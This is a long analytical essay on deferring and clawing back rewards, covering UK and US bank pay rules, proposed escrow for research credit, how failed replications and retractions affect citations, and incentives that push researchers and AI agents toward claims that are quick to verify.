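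In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets *Remuneration* rules for "material risk takers", the staff whose work can significantly affect a bank's risks. Small banks don't have to defer bonuses or claw them back. Larger banks don't have to defer bonuses for staff who earn up to £660,000 in total, if bonuses make up no more than 33% of that. They must still be able to claw those bonuses back for at least a year, or five years for any part they choose to defer. For other risk takers, the bank must defer at least 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that, for at least four years. On a £1 million bonus, it can pay £532,000 immediately and £117,000 a year for the next four years. At least half of the bonus must be in shares or similar instruments, which usually lose value if the bank does badly.

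The bank can claw back these other risk takers' bonuses for seven years after awarding them, or ten for a senior manager if an investigation is under way. The Bank of England counted the seven years from the award because some firms worried that adding clawback to deferral would discourage long deferrals. During an investigation, the PRA expects the bank to stop all of the person's deferred pay from vesting until it has made a decision.

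Bankers can't escape these rules by changing jobs. A new employer may compensate a banker for deferred pay lost by leaving, but the contract must let the new employer reduce or recover that money if the old bank later finds misconduct, a material error or a serious failure of risk management. The old bank has to give its reasons and give the banker a chance to respond.

### Recovery without deferral or fault

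Rule 10D-1 of the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, applies to listed companies in general, not only banks. The rule, adopted in *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022), directs stock exchanges to make these companies recover executives' bonuses after certain accounting errors. It doesn't require companies to defer the bonuses first.

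Suppose an executive receives $1 million based on reported profits, and the company later has to correct its accounts. If the executive would have received only $700,000 under the corrected figures, the company must recover $300,000. National Law Review's *SEC Adopts Long-Awaited Clawback Rules* explains that the calculation ignores tax, so the executive may owe more than they received after tax. According to Cooley PubCo's *SEC adopts clawback rules* (2022), the SEC accepted that some executives would have to repay money despite having no direct role in the error.

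| | UK malus | UK clawback | US Rule 10D-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the company takes | Deferred pay that hasn't vested | Pay that has vested | Pay above what the corrected accounts would have earned |
| Reasons | Misbehaviour or material error, a serious failure of risk management, or a material financial downturn | Misbehaviour or material error, or a serious failure of risk management | A required correction of the accounts |
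| Period covered | Until the pay vests | Seven years from the award, up to ten for some senior managers, and as little as one for larger banks' staff who are exempt from deferral | The three completed financial years before the company has to correct its accounts |
| Is personal fault necessary? | No | Not always, but the bank must consider how responsible the person was | No |

The UK rules require stronger grounds for clawing back vested pay than for cancelling deferred pay. A downturn is grounds only for cancellation.

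### How long to wait

People usually prefer money now to the same amount later. At a discount rate of 10% a year, pay deferred for four years must be about 1.46 times as large (1.1⁴) to be worth the same to the recipient. Economists Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp analyse how long an employer should defer pay. Waiting reveals more about what an employee did but makes the pay less valuable to an impatient employee, so the best delay balances these two effects.

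For example, suppose a banker can gain the equivalent of £100,000 today by taking a hidden risk, and loses the whole deferred bonus if the bank discovers the risk in time. If the bonus is payable after t years and F(t) is the chance of discovery by then, the smallest bonus that deters the banker is

bonus needed = £100,000 × 1.1ᵗ / F(t)

The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) provides some evidence for F(t). In an internal analysis of recent cases, fewer than half of the bad outcomes came to light within three years of the decisions that caused them, but 70% did within four. The table uses 45% for three years and invented figures beyond four.

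| Wait | Chance of discovery by then | Bonus needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 45% | £296,000 |
| 4 years | 70% | £209,000 |
| 5 years | 80% | £201,000 |
| 7 years | 90% | £217,000 |
| 10 years | 97% | £267,000 |

If waiting costs the bank nothing, five years is the cheapest option here. But if only 76% of problems came to light within five years, four years would be cheaper. A payer therefore needs to know how quickly problems come to light in its own field before it sets a delay.

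Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp also find that a mandatory delay can backfire. If the law required a ten-year wait, the bonus needed in the example would rise to £267,000. The bank might find this too expensive and pay a higher salary instead, which the banker would keep even after taking the hidden risk.

### What the UK changes can show

In October 2025, the PRA cut the minimum deferral for the most senior managers from seven years to four, partly because of the 70% figure. It also allowed their instalments to start vesting immediately instead of in the third year. For someone with a 10% discount rate, this raises the value of a £1 million bonus on the day of the award from about £776,000 to £903,000, assuming equal yearly instalments.

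The PRA expects shorter deferral to help banks attract and keep staff, and thinks it could lead them to pay more in bonuses and less in salary. More pay would then depend on how risks turn out, even though banks would hold back each bonus for less time. These are predictions, and the policy statement's evidence on departures is thin. Three respondents to the consultation said that needing approval for retention bonuses had made it harder to keep staff, but firms have an obvious interest in looser rules.

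The discovery figures don't show whether deferral makes bankers more careful. Finding that out would require comparing the risk-taking, pay and departures of similar bankers with and without deferral. The figures also leave out undiscovered problems, so they may make the usual delay look too short.

Deterrence also depends on how often companies use malus and clawback. If a bank discovers 70% of hidden risks in time but recovers the bonus in only 10% of those cases, a banker who takes a hidden risk has a 7% chance of losing the money. The FSB wanted firms to disclose each year how much deferred pay they had cancelled, which would help outsiders measure how often this happens. Less information may soon be available in the US. Akin's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the SEC proposed removing the clawback checkboxes from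 the covers of annual reports, along with some related disclosures, though companies would still have to recover the pay.

### Escrow designs for research

Tomašev and colleagues' royalty escrow, described earlier, is a published proposal for holding back income from research. The four designs below are hypothetical adaptations of the banking rules.

**Escrowed grant money.** A funder could pay for salaries and equipment as usual, and put another £50,000 in escrow until someone replicates the team's main claim. The PRA requires salaries to be high enough that a bank can pay no bonus, and researchers need similar protection. The funder could also add interest, as the PRA allows banks to do with deferred cash. Someone with a 10% discount rate would need 1.46 times the immediate payment to accept a four-year wait without interest, but only 1.25 times with 4% interest. If the claim fails, the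 money should go towards other replications, so that the funder doesn't profit from failures.

With provisional publication, a journal could publish a paper immediately but label its main claim "unconfirmed" until the claim passes a check. Hiring committees could give an unconfirmed claim only part of its credit. The journal wouldn't have to take anything back if the claim failed, but the label would have little effect if committees ignored it.

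The organisers of a £100,000 prize could pay £40,000 at the announcement, £30,000 after one successful replication and £30,000 after a second. If the replications are independent and both are run by the careful replicator from earlier examples, a true claim would earn £91,300 on average and a false one £41,575. The organisers should keep the first payment small, because it makes up nearly all of what a false claim earns.

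A developer could hold back an AI agent's training reward by saving a record of its work and training on it only after the replication verdict. The agent doesn't need an income while it waits, so the developer doesn't have to increase the reward to compensate for the delay. However, learning from old records has the problems described earlier.

### Where research differs from banking

A bank can release deferred pay after four years without bad news because a bad loan eventually causes a loss, whether or not anyone looks for one. A false research claim can go unnoticed indefinitely if nobody tries to replicate it, so a funder that followed the same rule would reward researchers whose work nobody had checked. Payment from a research escrow should depend on a replication verdict, with a separate rule for claims that never get one, such as paying a share equal to the team's pass rate in random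 checks.

A funder also can't withhold the reputation a researcher gains from announcing a claim. An announcement can bring invitations, collaborators and a better job within months. Suppose these benefits are worth 70 to a researcher and the escrowed money is worth 30. After a careful check, a false claim earns 71.5 on average and a true one earns 97. If the funder could withhold all 100, the averages would be 5 and 90. Escrow on its own is therefore a weak deterrent in fields where reputation matters more than money, unless colleagues also think less of the researcher when a claim fails.

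Honest researchers can make false claims, and a failed replication can be mistaken. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, about 11% of the claims that failed the check were true when researchers gamed their tests, and about 42% were true when they tested honestly. A payer that clawed back credit after every failed replication would therefore often punish researchers whose claims were true.

The UK distinction between malus and clawback suggests a fairer rule. After a failed replication, the payer could keep unpaid credit in escrow, but demand money back only if someone finds a specific fault. For an honest mistake, it could recover only the excess reward, as the US remedy does, and reserve larger penalties for misconduct. Authors who report their own mistakes should perhaps keep some of the money, because otherwise they would lose more by correcting a mistake than by staying silent.

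Recovering the money also gets harder as a team disperses. Suppose six authors share £60,000 equally, and by the time their claim fails, two have left research and moved abroad. If the funder can't reach them, it recovers at most £40,000, unless it makes the other four pay for their colleagues. The British rules for bankers who change jobs work because the same regulator supervises both banks. A university in another country may have no reason to help a funder recover a former employee's prize money. Keeping the money in escrow avoids this problem, but the funder must still record who is owed what.

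Tomašev and colleagues suggest letting researchers sell their future reward to investors, but a researcher who sells all of it no longer loses money if the claim fails. For the same reason, the FSB wanted bankers not to insure their deferred pay. The payer could let researchers sell only half. Investors would also have a reason to examine the claim before buying.

### Taking a reward back from an AI model

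An AI model can't return a reward the way a person can repay £10,000, because the reward has already changed its weights. An equal penalty later doesn't necessarily reverse that change.

Suppose a simple agent, with one adjustable number and a learning rate of 1, chooses between an honest analysis and a trick, each with a 50% chance. It uses the trick and receives a reward of 1, and a standard training update raises the trick's probability to 62%. The claim then fails to replicate, so the developer applies a reward of −1 to the same choice. The probability falls only to 53%, because the update is smaller when the choice is already more likely. Between the two updates, the agent has also been using the trick more often and may have earned other rewards for it.

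The developer could save the exact change a reward made to the weights and subtract it later. This would work if nothing else had happened since, but any later training started from the altered model, and the agent may have gathered different data because of the change. Restoring a copy saved before the reward would remove these effects, along with everything useful the model had learned since. Even then, other models trained on its output would keep what they had learned. Holding back the reward avoids these problems, but the model can't learn from its latest claims until the verdicts arrive.

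## Whether failed replications and retractions remove credit

In academic publishing, researchers already receive credit before others test their claims. If a claim later fails, they lose only the credit that colleagues, journals and employers decide to take back. The drop in citations is the easiest part of that loss to measure.

In the earlier example with gaming, 53% of announced claims were true, but only 11% of those that failed the careful replicator's check were true. If researchers cited each claim in proportion to its chance of being true, a failed check would cut citations by about 80%, which is far more than the measured effects.

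### Citations after a failed replication

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, followed 80 papers from three replication projects covering psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had an average of 153 more citations than those that replicated. They were already getting about 16 more citations a year before the replications were published, and that gap didn't change significantly afterwards. The pattern may not extend to other papers, since Lewandowsky and Oberauer's *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that citations don't predict replicability. But the size of the original gap matters less here than the fact that publishing the failures didn't close it.

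Two studies of the Reproducibility Project: Psychology also found little effect. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) examined 95 of the project's replications and found little change in citations under any of its definitions of success. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) compared failed with successful replications among 98 articles and found that failure lowered citations by 5–9%, which was not significantly different from zero.

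Coupé and Reed (2021), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, collected 204 replicated economics studies, 111 of which had a negative replication. They matched as many as they could with unreplicated papers of the same age, field and citation history. Being replicated added 0.5 to 2 citations a year in their preferred estimates, perhaps because the replication drew attention to the original. Studies with negative replications did no worse in citations than those with positive or mixed ones.

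*Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) examines 56 comments that the *American Economic Review* published on its own papers between 2010 and 2020. In 46 cases, the original paper received more citations per year after the comment than before. Influential papers often gain citations as they age, so the study also compares the 20 most-cited originals with other papers from the same issues, and finds similar trends. Among 40 papers with enough data, citation growth departed from its earlier trend for 23, but citations fell significantly for only five.

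In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) studied 228 psychology papers that failed to replicate. The failure was associated with an average citation decline of 14%, and the decline grew over time.

### Why the estimates differ

The studies may disagree partly because the teams tracked citations for different lengths of time. Suppose the citation loss from a failed replication starts at zero and grows steadily by two percentage points a year. The loss would average 14% over 14 years but only 3% over the first three. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had as little as one year of data after some of the replications. Coupé and Reed required only three years, although they found no growing penalty in the papers they could follow for five.

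Small effects are also hard to detect in papers that few people cite, and Coupé and Reed found close matches mainly for such papers. For a paper with three citations a year, a 14% decline is less than half a citation a year. Their median estimates for individual years ranged from 0.4 fewer citations to 1.7 more, so their results don't rule out a decline as large as the one in psychology.

The measured effect of a failed replication also depends on the comparison group. If replication attracts attention whatever the result, comparing papers that failed to replicate with unreplicated papers combines the extra attention with any penalty for failing. Comparing them with successfully replicated papers removes the attention effect, but it measures the reward for success together with the penalty for failure. According to Times Higher Education's *Papers that fail to replicate 'less likely to be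 cited'*, Clark and her co-authors compared papers that failed to replicate with papers that had not failed to replicate.

None of these differences brings the estimates near 80%. Even a 14% decline leaves a failed claim with most of its citations.

### How often later papers mention the failure

A citation can criticise a paper, so a citation count alone doesn't show whether people still believe the paper's claim. For *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (2021), Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues therefore read 604 papers that cited five psychology studies before or after large replications contradicted them. The replications had 23 to 211 times as many participants as the original studies.

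One of the five was a 1998 study of ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves less of it for the next task. It received 191 citations in 2015, the year before the replication, and 199 in 2019. Of the citations the team classified, about 79% were favourable before the replication and 77% after. Citations of a 1988 study on facial feedback, the idea that facial expressions influence emotions, fell from 56 to 41 over the same years, while other papers from the same journal and year gained citations. The share of the study's citations that were favourable fell from 88% to 78%.

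The table shows how often later papers that cited an original study also cited the replication or, in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's count, acknowledged the failure.

| Original work | Share mentioning the replication or failure | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 98 psychology articles from 2008 | Under 3% | Von Hippel |
| Failed papers in psychology, economics, *Nature* and *Science* | 12% | Serra-Garcia and Gneezy |
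| Economics papers with a published comment, when cited in three leading journals | 20% | Ankel-Peters and colleagues |
| Ego depletion, 1998 study | About 20% | Hardwicke and colleagues |
| Facial feedback | 13%, rising to 41% | Hardwicke and colleagues |
| Two studies of flag and money priming | Never above 50% | Hardwicke and colleagues |
| Ego depletion, 2014 study | Over 88% | Hardwicke and colleagues |

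Visibility probably explains some of this range. The Reproducibility Project: Psychology reported its replications together in one article, so someone looking up a single study from 2008 could easily miss the result. The 2014 ego-depletion study supplied the task that the replicators used, and only 36 papers had cited it by the end of 2019, so many of its readers may have found it through the replication. The Association for Psychological Science's *Methods*, which summarises von Hippel's work, adds that search engines rank much-cited originals above newer replications. Von Hippel suggests requiring authors to cite replications and building tools that check bibliographies for them. Zotero, a program for managing references, already warns users about retracted papers. Hardwicke and colleagues point out that a similar warning for replications would be harder to automate because someone has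 to judge which replications are relevant.

Better search tools wouldn't help when people already know about the criticism. The *American Economic Review* sends each comment to the original authors as part of its review. After the comments appeared, 68 original authors cited their own criticised work in 190 later papers, and only 22 of those papers also cited the comment.

### Good reasons to keep citing

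An 80% fall in citations would be too much to expect, because researchers cite papers for reasons other than endorsing their main claims. They may use a paper's method, describe the history of an idea or rely on another result in the same paper. They may also have good reasons to think the replication was wrong.

Hardwicke and colleagues found 60 cases in which a paper cited both the original study and its failed replication but still treated the original favourably, and 31 of these defended it explicitly. Across all the citing papers, the team identified 58 arguments for the originals. In 45 of them, the citing authors said that a difference in method or circumstances could explain the failure. In 11 they pointed to other evidence, and in two they questioned the replicators' expertise. Few of these defences came from the original authors, so self-interest can't explain most of them.

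Original authors and their critics also often disagree about whether a criticism succeeded. When Ankel-Peters and colleagues surveyed both sides of the economics debates, comment writers were much more likely than the original authors to think that later papers should cite the comment. But even comments that the original authors considered worth citing received few citations.

These reasons make it unwise to count every continued citation as an error, but they don't explain why so many papers cite the original study to support a claim and leave out a much larger replication. A researcher who thinks the replication is flawed can cite it and say why.

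Citations may follow reliability more closely when people have to use the work they cite. In systems biology, where researchers build computer models of living processes, *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* reports an average of 3.4 more citations for reproducible models in 2013–2020, or about 30% more. It's hard to build on a model that doesn't run. But this is a correlation, and careful modellers may also write better papers.

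### Retractions

A retraction, in which a journal withdraws a paper, reduces citations much more than a failed replication does. Coupé and Reed summarise two studies that compared retracted papers with similar ones. Furman and colleagues (2012) estimated a 65% drop in yearly citations in biomedicine, and Azoulay and colleagues (2015) estimated 69%.

About a third of the expected citations continue after a retraction, and Hardwicke and colleagues cite evidence that some of them are still favourable. The citations from before the retraction also remain. Suppose a paper would have received 20 citations a year for ten years, but the journal retracts it after three. If later citations fall by 67%, the paper ends up with about 106 of its 200 citations.

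A retraction can also reduce citations to an author's other work. According to Coupé and Reed, Lu and colleagues (2013) found that authors' earlier papers lost 6.9% of their yearly citations after a retraction, but lost none when the authors had reported the error themselves. This suggests that readers forgive people who correct their own mistakes, although comparing these two groups doesn't cleanly separate misconduct from honest error, because honest authors may learn of a mistake from someone else.

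Jin and colleagues (2019), also in Coupé and Reed's summary, found larger citation losses for the less eminent co-authors of a retracted paper than for the eminent ones. Readers may assume that the famous author was not at fault, even if he or she designed the study. Azoulay and colleagues also found a 5–10% drop in citations to papers on related subjects, so a retraction can reduce citations to researchers who had no part in it.

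The retraction figures don't show what would happen if more replications failed. Journals retract papers only on strong grounds. The publisher Wiley, for instance, requires a major error that would invalidate the conclusions. A single failed replication rarely proves such an error, and most papers with doubtful claims are never retracted.

### Correction at machine learning conferences

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which are less able than journals to correct published work. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the largest conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance, and that nothing requires its authors to withdraw it.

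In 2022, ICML gave an award to a paper on training private models from a condensed dataset. Critics replied that the method was no more private than a simple baseline, and that one of the proofs assumed something stronger than its conclusion. A 2014 paper on Doc2Vec, a method for turning documents into lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations, although its second author has publicly said that his co-author's results were not reproducible. A researcher found that the baseline a new training algorithm had beaten was badly tuned, but he reported this only on Twitter because he thought the field wouldn't value a paper about it.

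Some disputes concern what a result means. Several papers warned that AI models would deteriorate quickly if developers trained them on the output of earlier models. Critics found little or no deterioration when they kept real data in the training set. The original experiments can be correct for models trained only on the previous model's output even if the forecast about future models is wrong. A payer could keep the credit for the experimental result and withhold it for the forecast.

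Schaeffer and colleagues propose a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where reviewers would assess critiques and the conference would link each accepted one to the original paper. The original authors could respond. Several of the critiques Schaeffer and colleagues describe are their own, and they acknowledge relying partly on anecdotes.

One objection is that conferences already accept strong critiques. Agarwal and colleagues' paper on the use of too few runs in reinforcement learning, described earlier, won an award. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that reviewers often either have little interest in the criticized work or are connected to it. Another objection is that refutations can also be wrong. A team that challenged a method for protecting image classifiers from manipulation later found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims.

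NeurIPS's official reproducibility track, which began in 2026, gives some critics a more prominent place to publish. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted a broader track that would also cover misleading conclusions drawn from reproducible results. Neither kind of track would by itself take an award or a job away from the original authors.

### Citations, standing and jobs

Failed replications and retractions reduce a paper's future citations, especially after a retraction, more reliably than they lower its author's standing. Colleagues may privately trust a researcher less while continuing to cite the work. Hardwicke and colleagues mention an experiment in which psychologists changed their beliefs only modestly after seeing replication results. Researchers' earlier papers also lose citations after a retraction, which suggests that standing can fall too, though more for some authors than for others.

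Jobs and money are harder to recover because employers have usually made their decisions by the time a claim fails. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy note that most academic institutions consider citations when they decide on promotions. In Coupé and Reed's sample, which excluded faster replications, most replications appeared three to eight years after the original. If a researcher gets a permanent post in year four and the claim fails in year six, a fall in citations doesn't reverse the appointment. To take back jobs or money, an employer or funder would need a contract that allows it, like those in banking.

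The earlier example shows that citation losses take back little credit. Suppose a failed check reduces the total credit for a claim by 14%, and the careful replicator checks every claim.

| Rule | Average credit for a true claim | Average credit for a false claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay first, lose 14% after a failed check | 99% | 87% |
| Pay first, lose 67% after a failed check | 93% | 36% |
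| Withhold all credit until the claim passes | 90% | 5% |

The second rule imposes a loss as large as the one after a retraction whenever a replication fails, even if the replication itself is mistaken. It is still a much weaker deterrent than withholding the credit.

The last rule can cover only the credit that a payer controls, such as a prize or a promotion, and not citations or reputation.

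## The drift toward claims that are cheap to replicate

Withholding credit until a claim passes a check makes false claims less rewarding. It also changes which true claims are worth pursuing, because some take far longer to check than others. Researchers who notice this can move to topics where claims are quicker to check, and training can shift an AI agent toward those topics without anyone intending it.

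### A safe claim and an ambitious one

Suppose a researcher can work on two kinds of claim. A safe claim is worth 1 unit of credit, takes one month of work, passes its check 95% of the time and gets a verdict after three months. An ambitious claim is worth 12, takes six months, passes 55% of the time and gets a verdict after three years. The researcher starts the next claim while waiting. If credit loses 10% of its value for each year of waiting, and the wait is y years, the average credit per month of work is

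value × chance of passing × 0.9ʸ / months of work

| What the researcher counts | Safe claim | Ambitious claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full credit at announcement | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Credit only if the claim passes, ignoring the wait | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Credit only if the claim passes, losing 10% a year | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The risk of failure removes most of the ambitious claim's lead, and the delay then reverses the ranking if credit loses more than about 5% of its value a year. At 10% a year, the ambitious claim stays ahead if its check takes less than about 20 months. The delay alone would not reverse the ranking. If the ambitious claim passed 90% of the time, it would earn 1.31 a month even after a three-year wait.

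A deadline penalizes slow verdicts more than gradual discounting does, because it removes the late reward entirely instead of shrinking it. On a two-year contract, a researcher who makes only safe claims will see verdicts on 21 of them, for about 20 units of credit. The first verdict on an ambitious claim comes in month 42, 18 months after the contract ends. An AI agent whose training run ends after a year never receives the reward for an ambitious claim.

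### Measured and unmeasured work

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed how to pay someone who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. In a simple two-task version of their model, the employee cares about the total amount of effort, not how it is divided, and will do some work without a bonus. Any bonus for the measured task then leads the employee to put all their effort into it. If the employer needs both tasks done, a flat wage is better than a bonus. For example, paying teachers by test scores can lead them to neglect skills that the tests don't cover.

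A replication check measures whether a claim holds up, but not whether it was worth making. This is a reason to keep much of a researcher's pay as a salary that doesn't depend on checks, although the payer does eventually learn whether an ambitious claim holds up.

### Careless methods can survive the gate

*The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates 100 laboratories that never cheat or respond to incentives. One in ten new hypotheses is true. Extra effort reduces false positives but slows a laboratory down, and journals publish every positive new result and no negative ones. From time to time an old laboratory closes, and the most successful of ten randomly chosen laboratories founds a new one that copies its methods with small changes. Over many generations, effort falls and false findings spread.

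Replication slowed this decline but didn't stop it, even when half of all studies were replications and a laboratory lost 100 times the credit for a new finding if its result failed to replicate. The few careless laboratories that escaped detection were the most successful, so they had the most successors.

The simulated laboratories receive credit at publication and risk losing it later, which is closer to a clawback than to a gate. The table shows results for the careful and careless laboratories under a full gate, using a simplified version of the model. The careful replicator from earlier examples checks everything the laboratories announce.

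| Per 1,000 time steps | Careful laboratory | Careless laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Studies | 625 | 765 |
| Claims announced | 78 | 199 |
| Claims credited | 46 | 62 |
| Checks per credited claim | 1.7 | 3.2 |

The gate cuts the careless laboratory's advantage from about 2.5 times the credit to 1.3 times. The laboratory keeps some advantage because it tests more hypotheses and somebody else pays to sort the results. Charging claimants about 15% of a claim's credit for each failed check would make the two laboratories equal. But the same charge would reduce the ambitious claim's earnings to 0.97 a month and the safe claim's to 0.94, before counting any delay. A penalty large enough to discourage carelessness would therefore remove most of the remaining reward for ambition.

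A follow-up model, *The natural selection of good science* (2020), lets laboratories also put effort into choosing hypotheses that theory makes likely. The community then settles into either high effort with few false positives or minimal effort with many. Without theory, replication again fails to prevent the decline. Better theory would also help under a gate, although a laboratory that tests only what theory already makes likely will produce fewer surprising results.

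### Speed against reliability

Heesen (2018), in *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable*, considers a scientist who decides how sure to be of a result before publishing it. The scientist wants as much credit per unit of time as possible. If p is the chance that the result will hold up and λ(p) is the number of studies the scientist can finish per year at that standard, expected credit per year is

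C(p) = [cₐβp + cₑα(1 − p)] × λ(p)

Here a published result earns its author credit cₐ if it holds up and cₑ if it doesn't, and reviewers accept the two kinds with probabilities β and α, respectively. Greater reliability takes ever more time, and certainty is impossible. Social value has the same formula, except that an erroneous result is worth less to society than to its author. Heesen proves that the scientist will then aim for a reliability no higher than the social optimum, and usually lower.

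For example, suppose λ(p) = 1 − p² and reviewers accept all sound results and 40% of erroneous ones. A sound result is worth 1 to both the scientist and society, while a published error is worth 0.5 to the scientist and −0.5 to society. The scientist does best by publishing at 50% confidence, but society would prefer 64%. If errors earned no credit and did no harm, both would prefer 58%.

A perfect replication gate would therefore fix the problem Heesen describes, provided that nobody uses an erroneous claim before it is checked. But the model has no delay before credit and only one kind of project. If credit loses 10% of its value each year, a three-year wait multiplies C(p) by 0.73 whatever p is. The wait therefore doesn't change how carefully a scientist works on a given topic, but it does make that topic less attractive compared with one that has a three-month wait.

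### Why rewarding effort discourages risk

The two-claim example assumed that researchers care only about their average credit. Gross and Bergstrom (2023), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, assume instead that researchers dislike putting their livelihoods at risk. In their model, identical scientists each carry out one study, and the scientific community sees the results but not how hard anyone worked or how risky the project was. The model is meant for individuals and small teams, not projects like particle accelerators, where effort is visible.

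A failed study could mean the researcher took a worthwhile risk or hardly worked. If the community rewards failures generously, it protects risk-takers but removes the reason to work hard. If it rewards only successes, researchers choose projects that are likely to produce something. Gross and Bergstrom conclude that a planner who cared mostly about scientific progress could reward major discoveries richly enough to restore risk-taking. Scientists would be worse off under that scheme, so a community that sets its own rewards won't choose it.

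A replication gate increases this risk to livelihoods because more work ends with no credit. Suppose a researcher values income by its square root, so that each extra unit matters less. If credit comes at announcement, one ambitious claim is worth 3.46 to this researcher and six safe claims are worth 2.45. If credit depends on passing replication, the values fall to 1.91 and 2.38. The risk of failure therefore makes the safe claims the better choice for this researcher, even if every verdict arrives instantly.

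### Have verification rules changed what people study?

There is little direct evidence that research has drifted toward claims that are cheap to replicate. None of these models includes data on how research topics changed after a journal or funder introduced a verification rule, and in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation every new finding is worth the same. Smaldino and McElreath plausibly predict, but have not observed, that too much emphasis on replication favours some fields over others, since replication is difficult or impossible with large clinical samples or historical data.

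The way claims are selected for checking offers some indirect evidence of this drift. Feasibility strongly influenced which papers SCORE's teams replicated, and *Organic Syntheses* generally refuses procedures with very expensive ingredients, but neither shows that authors changed their research in response. Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers name pressure for quick results as one cause of risk aversion in research, which suggests that a longer wait for credit would affect what researchers choose to study.

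A better test would compare the topics journals covered before and after adopting a verification rule, using similar journals without one as a control. It would also have to track what authors publish elsewhere, because a strict journal's contents could change without any change in the field's research if historians continued the same work but stopped submitting it there.

### Mathematics that a computer can check

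Mathematical proofs can be unusually easy to check. If someone writes a proof in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, a computer can verify every step. No one has to collect new data, and the result doesn't depend on a random sample.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that most results followed a fixed procedure averaging about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. It also reports that OpenAI expanded these evaluations after the model's scores on existing mathematics benchmarks reached their ceiling.

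Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal version. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. If each family has one main result, about 216 still lack a formal proof. One specialist spending a week on each would need more than four years to check them.

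Formalising a proof also takes work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company's staff helped put the proofs from an earlier release into Lean. If credit required a Lean proof, mathematicians would have a reason to prefer areas where others have already formalised the basic definitions.

Even after a Lean check, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the advertised theorem, that the result is new and that it matters. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI itself judged which results were significant enough to publish.

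The release is weak evidence of drift, because the company had other reasons to choose mathematics. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes mathematics as marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that OpenAI tried the Millennium Prize Problems after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. The manuscripts also claim progress on questions that had been open for decades, so a claim that is easy to check can still be ambitious. Drift does the most harm in fields where the important claims are slow to check.

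### Remedies and how people could game them

The most obvious remedy is to give important claims more credit. Raising the ambitious claim's credit from 12 to 14 would bring its monthly average to 0.94, just above the safe claim's 0.93. But the safe claim would average more again if its author persuaded reviewers that it was worth 1.1 instead of 1. Judging importance later, by how much other people use the result, makes exaggeration harder but lengthens the wait for credit, and authors can still arrange for friends to cite them.

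A shared fund for costly replications would help if lack of money causes the delay. Cutting the ambitious claim's wait from three years to 18 months would raise its earnings to 0.94. The fund would not shorten a wait caused by following patients for three years. It would also tempt teams to design needlessly expensive studies, or to announce a doubtful claim to get a large second experiment for free. Making claimants pay part of the cost discourages this but favours rich laboratories.

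Payers could instead reward surprise. A common measure is log₂(1/q), where q is the probability that informed people gave the claim before the check. A claim they thought 90% likely earns 0.15 if it passes, and one they thought 1% likely earns 6.6. When the careful replicator does the check, these claims earn an average of 0.12 and 0.39, counting those that fail. Authors would therefore earn more by announcing many unlikely claims, and 85% of the 1% claims that pass are false. Requiring a second independent check lowers that share to 23%. Authors could also make a claim look less likely than it is by hiding encouraging pilot results or betting against it in a prediction market.

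Guaranteeing part of the credit protects people who take on long projects. In the example, awarding 11% of the ambitious claim's credit at announcement is enough to put it ahead of the safe claim. However, someone who could write up an empty "ambitious" project in a month would receive 1.32 for it, more than an honest safe claim earns. Whoever awards the credit could require evidence of progress, such as deposited data, but researchers might then stretch ordinary projects to qualify.

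Deciding on the guarantee before a project starts creates a different problem, which *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2021) illustrates with a decisive test for life on Mars. Suppose 70% of a field is sure there is none and 30% is equally sure there is. Reviewers who ask what they themselves would learn value the test at zero, because they all expect it to confirm their beliefs. But a researcher who believes in Martian life expects the test to change 70% of colleagues' minds. A payer should therefore ask reviewers what the field would learn, which raises their average valuation to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.

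A funder could also give the guarantee to people instead of projects. The sociologist James Evans told Inside Science that scientists need to spread risk over several projects, as venture capitalists do, and that funding investigators would let them. But if the funder renews those grants according to how many claims have passed replication, researchers will again want many quick, safe claims before the renewal date.
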